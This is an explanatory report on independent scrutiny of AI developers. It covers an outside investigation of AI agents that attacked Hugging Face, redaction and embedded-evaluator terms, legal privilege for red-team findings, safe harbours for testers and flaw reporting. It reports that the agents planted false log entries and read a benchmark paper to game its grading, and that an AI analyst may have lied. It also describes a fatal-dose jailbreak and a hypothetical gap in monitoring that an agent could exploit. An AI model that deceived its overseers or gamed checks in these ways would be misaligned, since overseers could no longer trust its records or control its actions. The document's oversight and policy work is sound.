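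Even an unredacted record can be wrong. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had planted false entries that made it look as though one command had run when another had. Every example the investigators found was a small, obvious test of the technique, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Three people couldn't read all the material, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of free use and eventually raised the team's speed limit tenfold. The model made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. It also tended to adopt the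 point of view of the agent it was reading about, so it could describe a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. The investigators say they can't rule out that it lied to them.

The investigators had no access to the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing what would have changed the agents' behaviour, for example by giving the same model a task it could complete honestly. They could read what the agents had done and request data from OpenAI's systems, but they couldn't search those systems themselves.

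OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. After further comments from OpenAI, the investigators corrected errors and edited the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report, which the investigators didn't see before publication.

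### What the redaction statement assures

The report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The investigators were from outside OpenAI and had seen the deleted material, so their statement gives readers some assurance that the text mentions every important deletion.

This assurance is limited, however. OpenAI may have removed other information that the investigators considered unimportant. The deletions that the text does mention may matter a great deal. For example, details of how OpenAI trained the main model might help explain why it behaved as it did. The statement also covers only "our conclusions", which concern the seven questions, so it would still be true if OpenAI had deleted a fact that reflected badly on its safeguards but had no bearing on the agents' behaviour.

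It also does not cover records that OpenAI never handed over or errors in the investigators' own analysis. The sampling exercise and the list of limitations address those separately.

The statement did give the investigators some leverage. If OpenAI had insisted on an important deletion and refused to let them describe it, they could have said at the top of the report that something important was missing. That would have embarrassed the company, although readers still wouldn't have known what had been deleted.

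### Criticism, and what a full investigation would need

Critics have focused on time, scope and dependence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the investigation "not exactly a complete study", citing the six days on site and the reliance on unreliable AI analysts. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Wijk and colleagues make most of these criticisms themselves in the report. They also say they were conscious that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, though unpaid testers can still depend on companies to invite them back.

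In OpenAI's defence, it brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way and gave them more data each time they asked. Wijk and colleagues think this set an excellent precedent, and it probably did, compared with no outside investigation. It is less clear whether this is a good model for the next incident, because another company could copy the redaction terms without sharing data as openly.

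METR had described a broader kind of investigation in a post the day before it signed the agreement. Investigators would also examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and might be corrected. Charnock and colleagues note that answering these questions might require saved versions of the model from different stages of training, the environments in which the agents worked, and enough computing power to run experiments. In an October proposal for assessing unreleased models, METR said that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, this includes training code and the company's simulation tools.

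Timing is another reason to have testers in place before anything goes wrong. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, and the investigators reached their agreement 16 days later. By then, OpenAI had locked the main model away. A team already working on site under a signed contract could have started sooner and would have known the systems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all leading AI companies to embed evaluators and have them examine significant incidents of real-world harm as well as the models.

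### Four levels of public disclosure

A contract also has to specify how much the public will learn. Charnock and colleagues set out four levels. At the lowest, the public learns nothing, not even that an assessment took place. The developer can still use the findings to fix its systems while avoiding leaks and bad publicity, which may persuade a reluctant company to take part. But outsiders can't press the company to act on findings they don't know about, and they can't judge the testers' work.

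At the next level, the testers announce only that they carried out an assessment, with the company's name, the purpose and the dates. This stops reviews from taking place entirely in secret and reveals almost nothing sensitive. But it can mislead, because "Independent experts assessed our monitoring" sounds like praise even if the experts found that the monitoring didn't work.

A summary report adds the main findings, the access the testers received, the limitations and the recommendations. The company could publish a response beside it, stating which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible for each and when it will be done. If testers used a standard rating system, readers could compare companies or follow one company over time. A summary takes less work to write and approve for publication than a full account, but it leaves out most of the evidence, so outside experts can't check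 the reasoning.

A detailed report includes that evidence and gives outsiders the best chance of finding a mistake, but it also takes the most time and carries the greatest risk of exposing a secret or a weakness. Charnock and colleagues want testers to publish one at least every quarter, listing any recommendations the company hasn't yet addressed. The Hugging Face report, which covered a single incident, came out four weeks after the investigators first arrived, so a quarterly report on a whole company is possible but would keep a small team very busy.

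The AI Evaluator Forum's letter lists minimum conditions for these reports, including that evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. It says AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.

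These conditions would make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by using a friendly reviewer. But Charnock and colleagues point out that few organisations can do this work, so a strict rule against any past connection with an AI company would exclude much of the available expertise. They favour disclosing and managing such connections instead.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

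Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. But two people familiar with the subsequent negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Another source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8.

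Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. Inexperienced testers may well make more mistakes, but a firm that earns its independence by building a good relationship with the company has a reason to be agreeable.

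On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16, each with different terms.

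Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

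Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks from early December to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

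METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer didn't intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, though OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, analyses the internal workings of models, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire's work may be useful, but it is the hardest of the four to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's idea of independence.

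Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the programme's assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening and considers the assessors credible, but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise.

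A right to interview staff is also little use if they are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders don't have the records to decide who is right, but the dispute could make other employees cautious either way.

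### An unfavourable finding that would help an attacker

Suppose an embedded tester at the pharmacy assistant's developer discovers that the company's monitoring misses an entire type of action by its internal agents, although the company has told customers that the monitoring covers everything. The gap will take three months to fix. To prove the finding, the tester would have to describe the gap, and an attacker could then use it. An agent could conceivably use it too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read ExploitGym's published paper to work out how the test would grade them.

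Under Amodei's limits, the developer could remove the description of the gap on the grounds that it is security-sensitive, but would have to leave the finding in. The developer might answer that the finding is also security-sensitive, because attackers would learn from it that a gap exists. The tester might suspect that the developer is protecting its advertising, and both could be right.

The outcome would depend on the contract. Under the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, the developer could delete both the finding and the explanation, and the tester could only warn readers that something important was missing. Under Apollo's terms, the tester could publish the finding but not its evidence. Under Transluce's, the tester couldn't publish the finding if it concerned an internal-only model, though the board committee would see everything. With an exit clause, the public might learn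 only that an assessment had taken place.

A better contract would let the tester publish one sentence that the developer can't remove. In this case, the tester would use it to state that the company's claim about complete monitoring is false and how serious they think the problem is. This would help an attacker very little, since it doesn't identify the type of action or the cause. The tester would also note in the report that the developer had redacted the evidence and that the redaction matters. The board committee would get the full version immediately. Because the public can't examine the evidence, a second tester could do so on site.

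The contract should also set a deadline for the fix. The tester would then check the fix and publish the explanation, unless publishing it could still help someone attack the system. If the developer missed the deadline, the tester could take the full finding to a government body.

Customers will rely on the false claim until the developer corrects it. The developer could fairly object that even one sentence invites people to look for the gap, but it can correct the claim the same day without describing the gap. If it refuses, someone has to rule on the redaction. For a dispute this serious, the contract should name an outside arbitrator who can read the full report and decide within days. A board committee is a better choice than the manager whose system failed, but it is still part of the organisation whose reputation is at stake.

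## Liability: when a written finding becomes evidence

Lawyers for anyone later harmed by the monitoring gap could use the embedded tester's report to argue that the company had known of the danger and kept selling. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who fear this may refuse embedded testers or limit what they see. They add that as long as assessments are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take on this legal risk.

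The developer's argument is that a written finding proves the company knew of a danger, that people who sue the company can obtain the finding, and that sharing it can forfeit whatever legal protection it had. On this argument, a careful company writes less and shares less. The closest American court rulings concern hacked companies, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork.

### Written findings as proof of knowledge

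Lawyers who handle data breaches worry that written findings will be used against their clients. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, report on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. One lawyer feared a report that recommends nine repairs to a client who then makes only three. If one of the other six would have stopped the next breach, the people suing could quote the company's own expert against it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes similar legal advice from a guide for companies, which warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design fault may later implicate the company.

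Suppose the pharmacy assistant's red-teamer writes her two-page account of the lethal-dose trick in March, and in May a customer takes an overdose on the assistant's advice. The account would help the customer's family show that the developer knew about the fault. It wouldn't prove that the same fault caused the overdose. If the developer had repaired the fault in April, the record of the repair would help its defence.

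Having no record is also risky. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that red-teaming remains the industry's standard of care (the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable company), even though the 2023 executive order that endorsed it is no longer in force. If a court agreed, a developer with no test records would have to explain why it hadn't tested. A developer's systems also produce AI logs whether or not anyone writes a report, and *Operational Agency* compares these logs with the internal safety documents that courts have long admitted in product-liability cases.

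### What the law keeps out of court

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant material from the other, within reason. This process is called discovery, and two rules limit it.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It can extend to a technical consultant if the lawyer needs the consultant's help to give that advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the developer could refuse to reveal what it told its lawyer about the lethal dose, but it couldn't use the privilege to hide that the assistant had given one.

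Work-product protection covers documents that a company, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. An opponent can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere.

Ordinary red-teaming fits neither rule well. Nobody has been hurt yet, so a lawsuit is only a possibility, and the developer is testing mainly to improve its product. Schwarcz and colleagues found that courts rarely protect the security tests companies run before a breach. After hackers broke into Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer, in 2015, the company tried to withhold technology audits done in the two previous years. The court called them "normal business functions performed on a regular basis" and said that putting a lawyer in charge made no difference.

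One exception came in a case against the restaurant chain Arby's, where the court protected messages between a lawyer and a consultant whose only job was to help the lawyer judge whether the company met a payment-card security standard. An AI developer could probably protect a similarly narrow review, such as a consultant's advice to its lawyer on whether a planned release would break the law, but it couldn't expect the same protection for all its red-teaming.

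### The Capital One report

Capital One, an American bank, discovered in July 2019 that someone had accessed data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. It already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to investigate any breach and report on it. The bank hired a law firm the day after the discovery, and within the week the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a new agreement. Mandiant would provide the same services on the same payment terms, but the lawyers would direct the work and receive the report.

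Customers sued Capital One over a data breach and asked for the report. A magistrate judge rejected the bank's claim of work-product protection, and a district judge in the Eastern District of Virginia upheld that order on June 25, 2020 (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*).

The judge accepted that a lawsuit was likely when Mandiant began its work. But the report also had business uses, so the bank had to show that it wouldn't have existed in essentially the same form without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank couldn't show this, because the services described in the old contract and the new agreement were identical. It had also paid Mandiant first from a retainer classed as a "business critical" expense and then from its cybersecurity budget, and had later relabelled the payments from that budget as legal expenses. The report had gone to about 50 employees, the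 board, four regulators and the bank's accountant, which the judge treated as a sign that the bank needed it for business and regulatory reasons.

The judge didn't decide whether sharing the report with regulators would have forfeited its protection, because the report had none. The customers received it under a protective order, a court order that restricts what recipients may do with confidential material, so the ruling didn't make the report public.

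Capital One objected that such rulings would push companies to stop keeping an investigator on call, or to hire one who didn't know their systems. The judge answered that companies could use a different vendor, a different scope of work or a separate team. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) observes that this is often harder than it sounds, and suggests that companies consider whether they need a report at all.

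Some companies have kept their documents protected. Experian, a credit-reporting company, kept a Mandiant report out of court in 2017. Mandiant's earlier work for Experian had been separate, and Experian's own response team hadn't received the full report. In 2021 a court protected documents that IBM had prepared for Marriott's lawyers, because the lawyers had hired IBM to solve a narrow problem related to the expected litigation. But courts have generally moved against protection since 2020, according to *Privilege Under Pressure*, the blogger Dissent's (2025) summary of a law firm's review of rulings up to 2023. Its first piece of advice is to assume that communications with an outside investigator aren't privileged.

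An AI developer is in much the same position as Capital One if it keeps a tester on contract, pays the tester from its safety budget and circulates the results to engineers. A court would probably order the developer to produce the tester's report.

### What claimants actually get

A right to request a document is of little use to someone who doesn't know the document exists. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examined disputes over AI and other automated systems and found that many ended before trial because the company held the decisive facts. Claimants must justify their requests for records, which they often can't do without the records themselves.

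TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, is their clearest example. Courts declined to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings in which the parties contested access. In 2015, a California court thought that published descriptions and validation studies were enough. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The defence in New Jersey could also point to FST, a similar program. An audit of FST's code had found an undocumented design choice, which later work showed had overstated the likelihood of guilt. That code was available only because another court had ordered its release. A judge might order disclosure of a two-page test report more readily than source code, but the family would have the same trouble proving that it needed something it had never seen.

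Current AI lawsuits don't yet settle how courts will treat red-team reports, since the known disputes are mostly about models, training data and user logs. In the New York Times's case against Microsoft and OpenAI and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, both begun in 2023, the AI companies have resisted requests for material by citing trade secrets and the difficulty of producing it. The parties in the Times case also dispute users' privacy and which logs OpenAI must keep. In other cases, including one brought by the estate of a patient named Lokken against the insurer UnitedHealth, defendants have argued that the AI played little part in the decision or that a human made the final decision. If that argument succeeds, the claimant may never get to request test results.

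The family would also find it harder to get evidence from the developer if they sued only the pharmacy chain, because courts give more protection to companies that aren't parties to the case. By then the developer might also have replaced the version of the assistant that gave the advice.

Developers therefore tend to overstate the risk that any one finding will reach an opponent, but they have better reason to fear the consequences if it does. Cen and colleagues found that when courts have ordered disclosure, the records have often exposed clear flaws and the case has settled.

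### When sharing forfeits protection

A company can waive attorney-client privilege by showing a privileged communication to any outsider. Some courts have suggested that even showing it to employees who don't need it for legal purposes could waive the privilege. Work-product protection is harder to waive, and a company may keep it unless the material reaches an adversary. As an exception, parties with a common interest can share privileged material with each other without waiving privilege.

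Some courts allow a company to give a privileged document to a government agency and still withhold it from private claimants, while others treat the disclosure as a waiver for everyone. Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021) describes a 2021 case against the law firm Clark Hill, which had shared a consultant's report on its own data breach with its IT staff and the FBI. The court cited this as further proof that the report wasn't a confidential communication with a lawyer, but declined to say whether giving a privileged report to the FBI would have waived the privilege.

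Waiver matters only if the document was protected in the first place. A routine red-team report usually isn't, so a developer that sends it to a contracted tester or a rival has no privilege to lose. Sharing does mean that more people know about the report and that a court could order more of them to produce it. That is a real drawback, but a smaller one than losing privilege.

### Whether companies write less

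Breach investigators have started writing less. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to produce one. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of their cases had produced a report before the Capital One ruling, and that at most a quarter did afterwards. An investigator said lawyers wanted a formal report in fewer than one case in twenty, since it would have to list everything the client had got wrong.

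The investigators thought this made their clients less secure. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses that a company needs to block. Staff who weren't at the briefing, or who join later, have nothing to consult. Managers are less likely to pay for a repair when there is no written recommendation to show them. The reports that do get written are also a biased sample, because lawyers are more willing to commission one when the client's defences were good. Most of the lawyers were less worried and thought spoken advice, or a memo from the lawyer, was usually enough.

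Outsiders also learn less. An insurance broker described lawyers who presented findings on slides but wouldn't let insurers keep copies or take photographs. One regulator had largely stopped asking for reports because there usually weren't any.

For tests done before a breach, the closest equivalent to ordinary red-teaming, Schwarcz and colleagues found only limited evidence of harm. Most people they interviewed thought the security benefits of testing far outweighed the legal risk. However, lawyers removed dramatic language and unrealistic deadlines from reports, and one told a testing firm to leave a bad assessment in draft.

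Interviews can't establish how common any of these practices are, and none of the interviewees were talking about AI. If AI developers behave similarly, fear of lawsuits won't stop most red-teaming, but it will make reports blander. It may also keep developers from writing any report after a serious accident, when outsiders most need one.

### One finding on three routes

How far the March account of the lethal-dose trick could travel depends on where the developer sends it.

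Giving an existing test report only to the developer's lawyers wouldn't make it privileged, and the family could still demand it. If the lawyers commissioned a new analysis after the overdose to prepare the company's defence, a court would probably protect it, provided the work differed from the red team's usual job and few people outside the legal team saw it. The law is unsettled when a document has both legal and practical uses, and courts apply different tests. Sharing the analysis with engineers who need it to repair the assistant would weaken the claim to protection. Even if that claim succeeded, the family could seek the original transcripts.

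If the developer sends the account to a contracted tester, the family could seek it from either of them. The tester would be harder to compel because it isn't a party to the lawsuit, but a confidentiality agreement wouldn't override a court order. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the contract require the tester to tell the developer about any such demand, unless the law forbids it, and to seek a protective order or confidential treatment where possible. If the developer also sent the tester its lawyers' analysis, it would risk losing attorney-client privilege over that document. Work-product protection would be more likely to survive, because a tester isn't normally an adversary. It is uncertain how a court would treat an embedded tester who has a contractual right to publish.

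A regulator that receives the account could use it to investigate the developer. Other agencies might also ask for it. A lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, often requests anything a company has given to another part of government. The family could still demand the original from the developer. Depending on the court, it might also be able to get a privileged analysis that the developer had shared with the regulator. A reporting law can remove this doubt. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, for example, submitting a required report doesn't waive privilege. Public-records law might separately give access to whatever the agency holds.

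### Proposed protections

A self-audit privilege would protect a company's critical review of its own conduct, whether or not a lawyer took part. The red team could write bluntly, and engineers could read the result without weakening the company's claim to privilege. But a developer could label every embarrassing document a self-audit, much as companies now copy in a lawyer to claim privilege, so the law would have to define which reviews qualify.

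Schwarcz and colleagues propose a narrower bargain for cyberattacks. Material produced while responding to an attack would be confidential whether or not lawyers were involved, but the company would have to disclose specified evidence and analysis of how the breach happened. Lawyers would then have less reason to control the investigation, and the company couldn't use confidentiality to hide its failures. They would also limit the use of later security improvements as evidence against the company that made them.

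A legislature could apply the same idea to shared AI findings. A rival or regulator could use the March account to look for the fault elsewhere, but the family couldn't offer the act of sharing it as an admission of guilt. Such a rule would protect less than a privilege, because the family could still obtain the account and use it to look for other evidence.

Reducing penalties for companies that report promptly would keep the evidence available, but it would work only if companies believed the promise. Many of the lawyers in the interviews saw little point in cooperating with the FTC because they thought it would either lack the staff to bring a case or punish the company harshly even if it had helped. One lawyer always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial-markets regulator, because his clients needed a good relationship with it. A reduction written into law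 would persuade companies more than a general reputation for leniency. It shouldn't cover a company that knew of the danger for months and reported it only when a newspaper was about to. It also wouldn't prevent private lawsuits, which may be what developers fear most.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* takes the opposite approach, arguing that if the law required developers to document dangers and let outsiders scrutinise the documents, a company could no longer protect itself by staying silent. It would also have a stronger reason to fix what it found, since the record would count against it if it didn't. This seems right for basic facts such as which tests the company ran and their results. It is less convincing for candid opinion, because a law can require an engineer to write a risk assessment but can't easily make it frank.

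### The objection from injured people

American patient-safety law and aviation's confidential reporting system are the usual models for protecting candid safety reports. But protections that encourage a nurse or a pilot to admit a mistake may not suit a company deciding whether to keep selling a product. The family of the customer who took the overdose would have good reason to object to a new privilege for AI developers, because it could take away the one document that shows what the company knew. They already know less than the developer, have less money and can't rerun the model.

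The usual reply is that the law can protect the analysis while still letting litigants obtain the facts. The family would get the transcripts, the version of the assistant, the date of the test and the record of any repair. The red team's opinions about what might go wrong next, and its ranking of possible fixes, would stay confidential. The law already makes a similar distinction. Schwarcz and colleagues note that people suing over a breach can usually get the underlying event logs and network diagrams, even when a court protects the consultant's report.

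But raw facts are much less useful to people who can't analyse them. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave most of the reading to an AI model. A family given similar records without such help would have the facts but little ability to use them. Cen and colleagues suggest that courts can sometimes substitute one kind of access for another. For example, a claimant could get user logs, the ability to query the model and enough computing power instead of access to the model's internal workings. That would help if the developer paid for it or a court could appoint someone to do the analysis.

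The date the company learned of the danger also needs to count as a fact, even if it appears only in a protected analysis. Otherwise a developer could shield its most important admission by putting it only in that analysis. A reasonable law would require a short factual statement of what the company found, when it found it, whom it told and what they did about it, and would remove the protection if the statement was false. Without this requirement, a self-audit privilege would leave injured people worse off than they are now.

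Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger in protecting auditors, that of a "liability gap" in which nobody is liable for the harm. They support safe harbours, which shield people who act in good faith and within set rules, but only for auditors who follow established good practice.

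## Independent testers without a contract: legal risk and flaw reports

Many people who find faults in AI systems have no contract with the developer. Suppose a pharmacy lecturer gives the pharmacy assistant a blank table of medicines and asks it to fill in the fatal doses. It does so, although it refuses the same question in ordinary conversation. She repeats the test with 50 medicines and gets a fatal dose for 34 of them. Nobody invited her to run these tests, so she has no agreement with the developer on what she may test, whom she may tell or when she may publish, only the terms of service she accepted when she opened her account.

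### Proven risks and feared ones

Those terms probably forbid what she did. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much research of this kind, including bypassing a model's safeguards. The developer could close her account or try to sue her.

Account suspension is the better-documented risk. Longpre and colleagues say they know of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, which also makes the claim hard to check. They describe only one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account without warning or explanation while he was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds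 of dollars in lost fees, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it difficult to open a new account.

Two American laws could support a lawsuit against an independent tester. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised, and security researchers have faced such claims. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue someone who gets round a technical barrier protecting copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues cite no case of an AI developer suing a good-faith safety researcher. Their nearest example is OpenAI's allegation that the New York Times hacked ChatGPT while gathering evidence for its copyright lawsuit, but a newspaper suing the company is in a very different position from someone who wants to report a flaw.

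Official statements have reduced the legal risk somewhat. In 2022, the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop recounts. Companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover research on problems such as a chatbot listing fatal doses, which may not count as a security problem. The Copyright Office declined to grant an exemption from section 1201 for research on AI trustworthiness, partly because it thought the section didn't apply to common testing techniques, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*. A researcher who used only those techniques would have a good answer to a threat under section 1201, but less common techniques could still be risky.

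Fear of these consequences may discourage more research than the consequences themselves. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers have chosen milder topics, shared findings only with close contacts, or waited to see what happened to others who went first. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among themselves and colleagues. They acknowledge that it omits people who decided against doing safety research, so it could understate the problem. Nobody seems to have measured how much research has been lost. Losing an account is a serious deterrent by itself, because a researcher may need it for all their other work.

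### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith.

The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who follows its published rules for reporting vulnerabilities. It would treat their research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the copyright law, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would state that the research was done in good faith.

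Under the second promise, a technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and wouldn't restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. It would run an access programme with independent and timely review of proposals. A researcher whose account it had closed could appeal through a transparent process, and would get the account back if the research had been in good faith.

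In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover, avoid disrupting services or harming users, and promptly report what they found. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if releasing them would break the law. If they came across someone else's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. The lecturer would meet these conditions if she told the developer about the table trick straight away, but not if she posted it online first.

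Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the company can't be the only judge of good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their protections for security research. A researcher can't rely on such protection when the company would prefer to keep the finding quiet.

Longpre and colleagues argue that a criminal couldn't get protection just by claiming to be a researcher, because protection would depend on what the person did, which a court could examine afterwards. The promise wouldn't cover someone who used the table trick to plan a poisoning, because they would have broken the law and reported nothing.

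This works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide while the account is still active whether fifty questions about fatal doses come from a lecturer or from someone planning a poisoning. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for research using Meta's data. Alternatively, the company could keep suspending suspicious accounts but hear appeals quickly.

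Vetting testers in advance seems better for the most dangerous subjects, since reviewing their conduct later doesn't undo the release of instructions for making a weapon. But companies might accept only friendly institutions as partners, and a skilled hobbyist may not belong to an institution. For less dangerous research, a fast appeal would probably be enough.

### Which developers have adopted such terms

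Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* reports that none of the seven developers examined in 2024 offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI came closest to adopting the proposal. After reading an early draft of it, the company extended its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous.

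In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws, released a standard safe harbour for AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises to exempt good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and not to sue or report the researcher. The protection may not cover conduct such as withholding findings until the company pays or copying a system to build a competing product. The statement doesn't include an appeal process for people whose accounts are closed, can't bind third parties, and doesn't list any developers that have adopted it.

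Even a researcher who doesn't fear a lawsuit needs somewhere to send a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, compared the routes developers offered for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026.

| Developer | Reporting route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model | Open to anyone, unpaid and without a non-disclosure agreement; researchers may tell other affected developers and may publish once they have agreed the timing |
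| Anthropic and OpenAI | Paid programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Only for accepted applicants, who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No jailbreak route in their vulnerability programmes | Google relies on feedback buttons in its products; SpaceXAI gives an email address |

Anthropic's open cyber route gives outsiders much of the publishing freedom that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it covers only one type of jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether existing safe harbours protect people who report jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

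In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to SpaceXAI's email address that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. He and Gleave suspect that fear of liability leads some companies to ignore such reports, but they have no direct evidence that it explains this case. Google says it doesn't run a jailbreak programme because repairs require long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

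### What goes into a flaw report

A flaw report is a structured description of a fault, written for the people who can fix it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form based on those used in software security. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises what the form contains.

The lecturer would name the assistant and its version, give the times of her tests, and describe the fault. She would include the blank table and her prompt so that an engineer could repeat the test. She would also say which of the developer's policies the answers violated, and add tags to help the developer decide how urgent the problem is. Because a model's answers vary, Longpre and Appel recommend stating how often the fault appears. She would therefore report that it appeared for 34 of 50 medicines, which is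 much more useful to the developer than one alarming screenshot.

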